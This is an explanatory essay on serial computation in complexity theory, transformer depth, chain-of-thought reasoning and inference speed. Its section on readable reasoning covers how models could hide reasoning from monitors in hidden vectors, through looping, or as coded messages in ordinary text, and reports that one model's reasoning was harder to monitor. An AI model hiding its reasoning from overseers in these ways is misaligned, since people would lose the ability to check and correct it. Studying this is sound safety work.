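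Liu and colleagues have a less formal argument for ordinary decision problems. A learning program often judges a policy by following it to the end of a trial and adding up the rewards. It can run thousands of trials at once, which makes the average more reliable, but a trial of N steps still takes N steps unless there is a way to jump ahead. They also cite an experiment by Kevin Wang and colleagues with a simulated humanoid body, in which a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units. This fits the hypothesis, but the shape of a network also affects how well it learns, so the extra serial steps may not fully explain the result.

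### School arithmetic and time-lock puzzles

The claim about mathematical questions is the weakest of the four. Liu and colleagues start from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems used to test language models. A solver can draw each problem as a diagram in which every quantity depends on earlier ones, then do the calculations in order. They compare this process to the arithmetic version of the circuit value problem, in which gates add and multiply numbers. That problem is P-complete, so they conclude that both school mathematics and harder mathematics are probably inherently serial.

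However, word problems are a special kind of arithmetic circuit. Suppose a shopkeeper doubles her stock of apples and buys 3 more on the first day, then triples the new stock and throws away 4 on the second. If she starts with x apples, she has 2x + 3 after the first day and 3(2x + 3) − 4 after the second. A helper who doesn't know x can simplify this to 6x + 5, which gives 35 if she starts with 5 apples. Other helpers can combine later pairs of days at the same time, because substituting one formula of this kind into another always gives a formula of the same kind. A story that lasts a thousand days takes ten rounds of combining, after which the shopkeeper puts in her starting number.

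A similar method works whenever the diagram is a tree, meaning that the solver uses each intermediate result only once. Evaluating tree-shaped arithmetic is in NC. Reusing results doesn't necessarily prevent a parallel speedup. Computational Complexity cites a general result for circuits that reuse intermediate results any number of times. These circuits have equivalents with a depth of about (log n)², as long as the degree (highest total power) of the polynomial they compute grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

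Only problems that raise the degree very quickly fall outside this result. Repeatedly squaring a number doubles the degree each time, so 20 squarings give a power of more than a million. School word problems don't raise the degree this quickly. They are also short, with those in GSM8K taking two to eight steps, and a theory of how depth grows with problem size has little bearing on chains that short.

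Harder mathematics may well need long chains of steps, but this has to be shown some other way. A finished proof may look more serial than it is, because separate processors can check at the same time that each line follows from the lines before it, even if the mathematician needed each line to think of the next. Liu and colleagues also cite experiments in which one longer chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter ones, but these are evidence about how particular language models perform, not about how many serial steps mathematics requires.

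Cryptographers use repeated squaring when they want a computation to take a long time. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until somebody has done a set amount of serial work. The solver squares a number, divides the result by a large number n and keeps the remainder, then does the same to that remainder, for a total of t squarings. The final remainder unlocks the message. A solver with a million computers can speed up the arithmetic inside each squaring a little, but can't begin a squaring before the previous one is finished.

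The person who sets the puzzle has a shortcut, because they made n by multiplying two secret primes. If n is 77, which is 7 × 11, and the starting number is 2, ten squarings give the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. Somebody who knows the primes can divide 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder 4, and calculate the final answer directly as 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, there is no known way for anyone else to do this.

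In 1999 Rivest published a time-lock puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary desktop processor for about three and a half years. A time lock is meant to require a set number of steps in sequence, but the time they take depends on how fast each one can be done. The number of steps is also an assumption, because nobody has proved that repeated squaring is inherently serial, even assuming P differs from NC. Anyone who finds a fast way to factor n can also open the lock early.

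### Whether 2026 settled the question

All the arguments from P-completeness assume that P differs from NC. Another unproved separation, between TC0 and NC1, matters for neural networks and concerns much shallower circuits. TC0 contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows, if they may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Under standard assumptions, a single forward pass of an ordinary transformer, the usual kind of language model, can solve only problems in TC0. NC1 allows the depth to grow in proportion to log n but limits each gate to two inputs.

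A street performer's trick with five cups illustrates the difference. The performer shuffles the cups n times, each time rearranging them in one of 120 ways, and we want to know where every cup ends up. Combining the shuffles in pairs takes about log n rounds, so the problem is in NC1. Researchers suspect that no constant number of rounds is enough. Liu and colleagues explain that a constant-depth network would in effect have to store the result of every possible sequence of shuffles. Ten shuffles have about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences.

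At the beginning of 2026, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) described the separation of TC0 from NC1 as widely believed but unproven. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still described proving that an explicit function needs more than polynomial size in TC0 as a central open problem. AI systems then began to settle questions in complexity theory rapidly. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a list on Fortnow's website, groups the theoretical computer science results that OpenAI released in October into 40 families. One of them shows that random choices don't let computers with very little memory solve more problems. None of the 40 titles announces a separation of P from NC or of TC0 from NC1.

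The closest result came in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that VP differs from VNP. The proofs concern the permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that circuits using addition and multiplication can compute the determinant with polynomially many gates but need more than polynomially many for the permanent. This limit applies to circuits that treat each input number as a single unit. Ordinary computers can also work on the individual digits, and Fortnow wrote on 24 November that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. Those classes include P, NC, TC0 and NC1, so as of early December 2026, the separations of P from NC and of TC0 from NC1 seem as widely believed and as unproved as they were in January.

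Wei (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequentiality in P*, proves that a certain N-step process needs a number of rounds proportional to N. In this process, a single token travels through a network of relays and receives a little information about its route at each one. But the proof assumes that nobody can copy the token and that information reaches it only along the way. These conditions don't apply to a parallel computer with the whole route in its memory. It could process all the relays at once, using each relay's pointer to the next to find the destination two steps ahead. Repeating this would give the destination four steps ahead, then eight, much like the jumps in Rule 90. Wei's result applies to processes that must happen in a certain order in the physical world, and it doesn't separate P from NC.

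Recent events also give reason not to rely too much on what experts believe. Many experts had accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard kind of logic puzzle takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in the autumn. In response, Aaronson lowered his confidence that P differs from NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check) from 97 to 95 percent, then raised it to 96 after the VP result. The belief that P differs from NC is similar, though nobody has reported comparable evidence against it.

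Experts disagree about how soon the larger questions will be settled. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote on 25 November that a proof that P differs from NP "is not far". A week later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow still did not expect to see one in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Even that proof wouldn't settle whether P differs from NC, because every problem in P could have a fast parallel method even if the hardest problems in NP couldn't be solved in polynomial time.

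## How many dependent steps a neural network can take

Before transformers, neural networks for language were usually recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text as a list of numbers. To update the summary at the thousandth token, it needs the summary from the 999th, so reading a thousand tokens takes a thousand steps in a row.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. In each layer, attention updates a position's list by comparing a query from that position with a key from each earlier position, then averaging the values stored there, giving most weight to the best matches. Because a layer uses only results from the layer below, it can update all the lists at once. A transformer with 100 layers therefore processes a text in about 100 successive rounds, whether the text has ten tokens or a thousand.

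This helps most in training. A language model learns by predicting each token of an existing text from the tokens before it. Since the whole text is available from the start, a transformer can make a thousand predictions in one run through its layers, while a recurrent network must process the positions in order. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, give this parallelism, which suits modern hardware, as one reason for the transformer's success. Another is that training is more stable, because the corrections sent back through the network are less likely to shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The parallelism doesn't carry over to writing new text, which a transformer still does one token at a time.

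### The parallelism tradeoff

This design allows few serial steps. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that one forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC0, the class of functions computable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. A layer consists of multiplications, sums over positions and simple functions of single numbers. If the numbers have about log n bits for a text of n tokens, such circuits can do each of these operations in a fixed number of rounds, so a fixed number of layers also takes a fixed number of rounds, however long the text is.

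Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, an idea they call the parallelism tradeoff. They proved only that, unless TC0 contains all of P, no fixed transformer can solve a P-complete problem in one pass on inputs of every length. One such problem is deciding whether a list of if-then rules contradicts itself. They also list solving linear equations, but that is P-complete only if the unknowns must be nonnegative.

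The result describes what happens as inputs get longer, so it doesn't give the length at which a particular model will fail. A large enough transformer may solve every instance that fits in its input. Merrill and Sabharwal mention that the restriction could be useful if it steers training towards functions that are easier to learn, but they have no evidence for this.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a tighter limit for networks that round each result to a fixed number of digits, as real ones do. On long enough inputs, such a network can't even compute in one pass whether a row of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s.

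### How a chain of thought adds depth

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. Li and colleagues proved that when a transformer with a fixed number of layers writes and reads back T intermediate tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

In the proof, the model writes the value of one gate per token. For example, a circuit might compute NOT x and then combine the result with y in an AND gate. If x is 0 and y is 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate. The information attached to each position includes the type of the next gate and where to find its inputs.

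1. In the first pass, attention fetches x, the rest of the network applies NOT, and the model writes 1.
2. In the second pass, attention fetches y and the 1 that the model has just written. The network applies AND, and the model writes 1, which is the answer.

The same few layers would work for a circuit with a million gates, given a million passes. Each pass is no deeper than before, but each written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, so the next pass can start from it.

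The length of this chain depends on the number of gates, not on the depth of the circuit. For a circuit with a million gates in ten layers, a parallel machine would take ten rounds, but this construction writes a million tokens. A wider network can use fewer tokens because each pass can carry out a whole TC0 computation instead of one gate, though each pass still outputs only one token.

Very short chains add almost no computational power. Suppose the input has 1,000 tokens and the model writes ten tokens, each a yes or a no, so there are only 1,024 possible chains. A parallel machine can check all of them at once, testing whether each token is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the machine outputs that chain's answer. In general, a chain whose length grows only with log n leaves the model in TC0. *The Expressive Power of Transformers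 with Chain of Thought*, also by Merrill and Sabharwal, finds that a logarithmic chain adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds real power on sequential problems. With a chain of that length, the model can follow the street performer's five cups by writing down their order after every shuffle.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on four tasks: adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, combining shuffles of five objects, repeated squaring, and evaluating circuits. Only the addition is known to be easy to do in parallel. They trained some networks to give the answer directly and others to write out a chain of intermediate results first. A chain also gives a network more information to learn from, which could by itself explain any advantage.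 To test this, they trained another group to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back.

On the three harder tasks, the networks that wrote a chain did best, and the gap was largest for networks with few layers. In the shuffling task, networks without a chain mostly scored about 20 percent, the same as guessing among five objects. With a chain, a single layer was enough for repeated squaring. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from reusing results and not only from extra training. It also fits a 2022 experiment that Li and colleagues cite, in which a model wrote a row of dots instead of its reasoning. The dots gave it more passes but stored no results, and it did no better than when it answered at once.

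### How far a few layers can go

A thousand dependent facts don't always need a thousand steps, though. Suppose everyone in a very tall organization knows only the name of their own boss, and a clerk wants to know who is eight levels above her. She could work her way up the chain, asking each person for their boss's name. But if everyone asks their boss this at the same moment, everyone learns who is two levels above them. If everyone then asks that person for the name of whoever is two levels higher, they learn who is four levels above them, and a third round reaches eight. Each round doubles the distance, so ten rounds cover 1,024 levels.

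Computer scientists call this pointer doubling. Attention is well suited to it because, in a single layer, every position can look something up at another position. Sanford and colleagues tested it with a task in which the network finds the last earlier appearance of the current token, moves to the token that followed it, and repeats this k times. They proved that about log₂ k layers are enough, so a thousand hops need no more than 11 layers. They also proved that the number of layers can't be much smaller if a well-known conjecture is true. The conjecture is that parallel machines with limited memory need about log N rounds to tell one ring of N points from two rings of half that size. The transformers they trained needed about as many layers as predicted, and seemed to have learned a similar method.

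Designs that work more serially did worse on this task. Sanford and colleagues proved that recurrent networks need to be very large to solve it, because they read the text once and have to store in their summary anything a later hop might need. Shallow transformers with a chain of thought can't solve it efficiently either, because they don't update every pointer at once.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) extended this kind of result to two broader problems. One is tracking anything with a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of five cups. The other is deciding whether any route connects two points in a network. A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't solve either problem for inputs of every length, but one whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can.

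For tracking states over n tokens, the paper's construction needs four layers for each doubling of n, plus five. It can handle up to 64 tokens with 32 layers and about 262,000 with 80. The paper gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out a rounding step. For routes, the construction needs two layers for each doubling of the number of points, plus 18, so it can handle up to 128 points with 32 layers and about 2.1 billion with 80.

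The figure of 2.1 billion is misleading, however, because the construction uses a blank token for every combination of three points, to check in parallel whether a route from the first to the third can go through the second. That is about two million blank tokens for 128 points and about 10<sup>28</sup> for 2.1 billion. The network stays shallow because it does so much work at once, and beyond a few hundred points the amount of work becomes the main obstacle.

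Unless P equals NC, no network whose depth grows only with log n can solve P-complete problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit. A model needs either many more layers or a long chain of thought to solve them.

### Depth against width

If serial steps matter, a deeper network should do better than a wider one on tasks with long chains of dependent steps. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this on a version of the cup trick that allows 60 of the 120 possible shuffles. They trained transformers of various shapes on 100 million sequences and recorded how many shuffles the best network of each shape could follow with at least 95 percent accuracy.

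Depth helped far more than width. Doubling the number of shuffles a network could follow took about five more layers, while doubling its width added only about seven shuffles. According to the fitted lines, a network with 6 layers of width 512 can follow about 23 shuffles. Doubling its width raises this to 30, while adding 18 layers instead raises it to about 310. If the trend for width continued, a 6-layer network would have to be hundreds of trillions of units wide to match that. Each line fits its data closely, but theorists had already singled out this task as hard for shallow networks.

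The humanoid experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, from reinforcement learning, is a less artificial comparison. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals without demonstrations. Most earlier work of this kind used networks with two to five layers. According to the 2025 paper, the 4-layer network that performed worse than 8 layers of 256 units was 2,048 units wide, not 4,096. The deeper networks were also much smaller overall. Wang and colleagues put 32 layers of 256 units at around 2 million adjustable numbers, and 4 layers of 2,048 units at roughly 35 million.

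Performance tended to jump at certain depths. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. When a wall stood in the way, a network with 64 layers still fell, but one with 256 learned to vault over it. Performance on some tasks improved further at 1,024 layers.

But at least part of the benefit came during training. Each system had an actor, which chooses movements, and a critic, which judges them during training. When a robot arm had to push an object, deepening the critic helped more than deepening the actor. The finished robot needs only its actor, so the critic's extra serial steps improved training without adding to the time the robot needs to choose a movement. In a maze, deepening the actor mattered more, and the humanoid needed both. Earlier researchers had found that added depth helped little or even did harm. Wang and colleagues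 got it to work with several techniques that keep very deep networks trainable, so a shallow network's failure in one experiment doesn't prove that the task requires a long chain of dependent steps.

### Opaque serial depth

Layers are a convenient but vague unit for counting dependent steps. Engineers can disagree about whether a small normalizing step counts as a layer, and a layer that combines thousands of numbers involves a longer chain of operations than one that combines four. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose counting elementary operations instead. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of these operations that a model can complete without passing through something a person could read.

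Each operation in the count either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Numbers are added in pairs, so adding four numbers has a depth of 2. A network's depth is defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and isn't enormously larger than the network. Without the size limit, a giant table of answers would make every network count as shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of one circuit that computes the function, which gives an upper bound on the network's depth.

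They illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding up | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

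The four units in a layer work at the same time, so they don't increase one another's depth. The first hidden layer has only one input, so it has nothing to sum.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind did the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of Google language models. T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Upper bound for T tokens | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
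| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

These figures count individual operations such as additions and multiplications, so they are much larger than the number of layers. The smallest model has 26 layers, which works out to about 170 operations per layer. The figures also aren't comparable to steps of reasoning, since a single useful step might take hundreds of operations. Longer texts barely raise the bound. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations for the largest model, because a sum over twice as many positions needs one more round of additions.

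A long chain of thought doesn't raise the figure. Each token is treated as readable, so the count restarts whenever the model writes one. The model's total serial depth can be thousands of times greater than this figure, but most of that longer chain runs through text.

### Recurrent layers, loops and hidden vectors

Several designs let results flow from one step to the next without passing through text. Take a model with 100 layers that reasons for 1,000 steps. If a recurrent step counts as one layer, the longest hidden chains are roughly these:

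| Design | Longest hidden chain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer that writes a token at each step | 100 layers |
| The same transformer, looping through all its layers four times per token | 400 layers |
| Transformer with truly recurrent layers | 1,100 layers |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden vectors | 100,000 layers |

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. This adds depth without adding weights, and the number of loops can vary with the difficulty of the input. In the looped networks in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

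In a recurrent layer, the result at each token depends on that layer's result at the previous token. A hidden chain can therefore run through the layers and along the text, so the table adds 100 and 1,000. Some modern recurrent layers, such as those in Mamba, add much less depth because their recurrences can be computed in parallel with few dependent steps.

Reasoning in hidden vectors lets a model carry more information from one pass to the next than reasoning in tokens does. At the end of a pass, an ordinary model turns its final list of numbers, the hidden vector, into a token and discards the rest of the information in it. In Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, the model instead feeds the vector back into its first layer, so the next pass can use everything in it. Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from 262,144 possibilities, so a token carries at most 18 bits. Its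 hidden vector has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits, about a thousand times as many.

Hidden vectors don't shorten the chain of operations, though. The method can save time only if richer messages let the model finish in fewer passes.

It also brings back the problem that transformers solved, because training has to compute each hidden vector before the next. The tokens of an existing text are all known, so training can process them together. Liu and colleagues list recurrent networks, repeated layers and chains of thought among the methods that can provide more serial computation, but say that recurrence and depth often make training less stable.

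Long-term memory could remove the limit altogether. If a model can store hidden vectors, read them back in later conversations, process them further and store the result, the number of layers and the length of the text no longer limit the hidden chain.

### Whether the reasoning stays readable

The size of the hidden part matters because people, or other AI systems, can check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. An ordinary transformer can do only a limited amount of serial work between tokens, so a plan that takes many dependent steps has to pass through its chain of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models that needed a chain of thought to do well at a task struggled when asked to hide something in it from a monitor.

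But this argument covers only tasks that need a long chain. It doesn't guarantee that the words mean what they appear to mean, and in theory a model could learn to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also admit that they have no precise definition of "readable", and their calculation depends heavily on which parts of a model someone labels readable.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has proposed a more specific version. This version counts tokens as readable if they got their meaning from training on human text and the developer hasn't added new symbols or trained the model to use the old ones as a code for its hidden states. A chain of thought that gradually becomes garbled in later training still counts, which lets a company work out the depth of a planned model before training it. But a model with a low score may still have reasoning that nobody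 can follow, so Redwood Research also wants companies to test readability.

The measure also allows more complicated operations, each of which can be any function of two 32-bit numbers. This reduces the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, so a depth figure means little without the counting rules.

Redwood Research found that in open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If this continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow by about 22 percent a year and double every three to four years. Running every layer twice would double depth immediately. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 on this measure, but a thousand steps of hidden reasoning would give even a model as small as Gemma 3 1B a depth of nearly two million.

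Some high scores are misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, gets 12,200 steps of its depth from a routine that repeatedly rescales a set of only 16 numbers. The routine has no learned parameters, so it can hardly be doing secret reasoning. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in the measure. It takes the high score of Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, more seriously because that score comes from recurrent layers.

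The question became urgent in September 2026, after The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The supposed technique was recurrent depth, another name for looping. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). He also said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

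That would rule out thousands of hidden reasoning steps per token, but not a modest amount of looping. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning. Greater depth might be part of the reason, but the cause is unclear. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the looping as a rumour and questions whether looping has much to do with hidden chains of thought.

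It is also unclear from Pachocki's statement whether the depth is for one token or for a whole text, which can matter in a looped model. A transformer stores keys and values from earlier positions so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In one published design, later loops overwrite what earlier loops stored, to save memory. The first loop at a new token can then read results from the last loops at the previous token, so a hidden chain of dependent steps can run through the entire text even if each token gets only ten loops. Nothing public shows that Astra works this way.

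An independent tester tried to measure the effect from outside. The tester gave OpenAI's models long lists of small calculations on four variables and asked for only the final value, with no written reasoning. Astra could handle lists about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as GPT-4. The tester then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing every step, and wrote new versions that made this harder. One used only swaps between variables, and another used addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. On these versions, Astra's lead shrank to about a factor of three.

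The gap is striking for a model whose depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but it doesn't show that Astra has a longer hidden chain. Tracking swaps among four variables is the same problem as the cup trick with four cups, and a network can combine the swaps in pairs. A model that has learned a better parallel method could therefore track a much longer list of swaps with the same number of layers.

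## How fast a model can produce one token after another

The time a chain of reasoning takes is the number of forward passes in it multiplied by the time per pass. If a model writes 10,000 tokens before it answers, the user waits more than three minutes at 20 milliseconds per token, but ten seconds at 1 millisecond. Both chains have the same number of dependent steps, and the difference in speed comes from the chips and how a company divides each pass among them.

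### Inside a forward pass

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* divides the time for a forward pass into four parts:

- **Reading the weights.** The chip has to fetch nearly every weight from memory for every pass. An H100, an Nvidia GPU one generation newer than the A100, reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so one H100 would need 42 milliseconds. (It would also need more memory, because it holds only 80 gigabytes.)
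- **Arithmetic.** Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 140 billion operations. An H100 can do about a million billion a second, so this takes 0.14 milliseconds.
- **Sending data between chips.** This time depends on how much data the chips exchange and how much the connections can carry.
- **Fixed delays.** Starting an operation takes time however little data it involves. Epoch AI gives the example of eight H100s in one machine, which can need 30 microseconds to add up a single byte from each.

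An H100 serving one user would spend 300 times as long fetching weights as calculating with them. Companies avoid this waste by batching, which means the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for many users' conversations. A forward pass for up to about 300 conversations takes no longer than a pass for one, because the chip can calculate with some weights while it fetches others. Batching this embarrassingly parallel work therefore raises throughput up to 300 times, but it doesn't produce anyone's next token sooner.

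To shorten the pass itself, a company has to divide the weights among several GPUs that all read at once. Ten H100s can read 140 gigabytes in 4.2 milliseconds, but they have to exchange results before each new layer.

### Two estimates almost thirty times apart

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post by Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil, estimates that a model with 100 layers takes about 20 milliseconds per token on an A100. The chip takes at least 4.5 microseconds to multiply two matrices, however small they are, and about 100 microseconds if they are large enough to use the chip efficiently. Each layer requires at least two multiplications in sequence, so each token requires at least 200. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, so the model produces about 50 tokens a second.

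In 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had estimated only 0.7 milliseconds on the same type of GPU. He assumed that a company would cut each matrix into square blocks and give each block to a different GPU. His estimate depends on how small the blocks can get before the GPUs spend more time fetching numbers than multiplying them.

Suppose each block has m rows and m columns, and the batch contains m conversations. The GPU reads m² weights and m² inputs and writes m² outputs. At two bytes per number, that is 6m² bytes. It also does 2m³ operations. If the GPU does C operations and moves M bytes a second, the two jobs take equally long when m = 3C/M, and each then takes

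54C²/M³

seconds. An A100 does 312 trillion operations and moves about 2 trillion bytes a second, so m is about 470 and the time is 0.7 microseconds. The network between machines can raise this to 1.2 microseconds. Steinhardt added 1.5 microseconds of delay and allowed for GPUs that run at 30 to 50 percent of their rated speed, which brought each multiplication to 4 or 5 microseconds. A model with 160 multiplications in sequence then takes about 0.7 milliseconds per token. Its width doesn't matter, because a wider model can use more GPUs. For the large models of the time, this meant 512 to 2,048 of them.

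A company can generate tokens even faster by using its hardware less efficiently. If it halves both the side of each block and the batch, each GPU has an eighth of the arithmetic to do. Data then arrives too slowly to keep the GPU busy, so it works at half its former efficiency and finishes in a quarter of the time. In general, cutting utilization (the share of a chip's arithmetic capacity in use) by a factor of k cuts the time by a factor of k² and multiplies the cost per token by k. If this rule held without limit, a company could run a model 100 times faster for ten times the cost per token.

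The two estimates differ mainly in the time for one multiplication. Erdil's 100 microseconds applies to a GPU doing a large piece of work alone, while Steinhardt spreads the same work over so many GPUs that each does very little. Steinhardt's estimate therefore depends on how quickly hundreds of GPUs can combine their results. He acknowledged that delays would eventually make the k² rule fail, but he left them out of the formula.

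### Why adding chips eventually slows a model down

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) adds back the delays. If one GPU would need time W to read all the weights, N GPUs that share them equally need W/N. The arithmetic fits within this time as long as the batch isn't too large.

The GPUs also have to exchange results after every multiplication. A standard layer has four multiplications in sequence: one produces the queries, keys and values, one processes the output of attention, and two make up the rest of the layer. Erdil arranges the GPUs in a square grid, so that each exchange involves only the √N GPUs in one row or column. If they pass numbers around a ring, the partial sums need √N − 1 hops to add up, and the totals need another √N − 1 hops to reach every GPU. With L layers, r exchanges per layer and a delay of h per hop, the time per token is

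T = 2Lrh(√N − 1) + W/N

The first term grows as the company adds GPUs and the second shrinks. T is smallest where its derivative is zero:

Lrh/√N = W/N², so N = (W/Lrh)<sup>2/3</sup>

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 4 exchanges each, and a hop takes about 1 microsecond, so Lrh is about 320 microseconds. W is 140 gigabytes divided by 3.3 terabytes a second, or about 42,400 microseconds. The ratio of W to Lrh is about 133, which gives an optimum of 26 GPUs.

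| GPUs | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Total (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 42.4 | 24 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 89 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 235 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 194 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 102 |
| 1,024 | 0.04 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 50 |

A thousand GPUs working on one token would be slower than four. A company with a thousand GPUs would do better to split them into groups of 26, each serving different users. The additional groups would again increase throughput but not reduce latency.

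The last rows overstate the exchange times, because large groups of GPUs can combine their results faster in a branching tree than in a ring. Erdil's more detailed model uses a tree, with delays taken from Nvidia's communication software. For 1,024 GPUs in machines of eight, an exchange then takes 44 microseconds instead of 62. That is still far too slow for Steinhardt's estimate, because the exchanges for his 160 multiplications would take 7 milliseconds, ten times his total for the whole pass.

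The detailed model also includes about 4 microseconds to start each multiplication and 6.8 to start each exchange. Each token requires 320 of each, so these delays total 3.5 milliseconds per token, which would keep Llama 3 70B below 290 tokens a second on H100s even if reading the weights took no time. The simple formula leaves these delays out, so its estimate of 235 tokens a second is too high. In 2024 the fastest commercial service running this model on Nvidia GPUs reached about 150.

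### Larger models and faster memory

When the best number of GPUs is large, the shortest possible time per token is roughly

T ≈ 3(Lrh)<sup>2/3</sup>W<sup>1/3</sup>

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory, affects only W, so the model's speed rises with the cube root of bandwidth. Memory that is eight times as fast only doubles the speed. Shortening the delay per hop helps more. For Llama 3 70B, the full formula gives 308 tokens a second with twice the bandwidth and 362 with half the delay per hop.

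Cutting the number of exchanges from four per layer to two also gives 362. Google did this in its PaLM models by running attention and the rest of the layer in parallel. According to Erdil, the change brings only a minor gain in training, where delays matter less.

Doubling the number of layers doubles the time per token. Doubling the width adds only about 59 percent, even though it quadruples the number of weights. Adding layers so that a model can do more dependent steps in each pass therefore increases the time per token almost in proportion.

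Larger models usually have more and wider layers. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of weights, speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Erdil checks this against Google's best times for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Those times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Based on the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two.

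This rule applies to dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which divide part of each layer into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token, so the chips have fewer weights to read. In Erdil's detailed model, the fastest possible setup for DeepSeek-V3 produces 215 tokens a second, compared with 189 for Llama 3 70B, although DeepSeek-V3 has more than nine times as many weights. Both figures assume speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

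Newer GPUs have raised serial speed only slowly. For Llama 3 70B with one-byte weights, the detailed model gives a maximum of 105 tokens a second on the V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. The maximum rose 45 percent over two generations, while the rate of arithmetic per chip rose about eightfold.

### What speed costs

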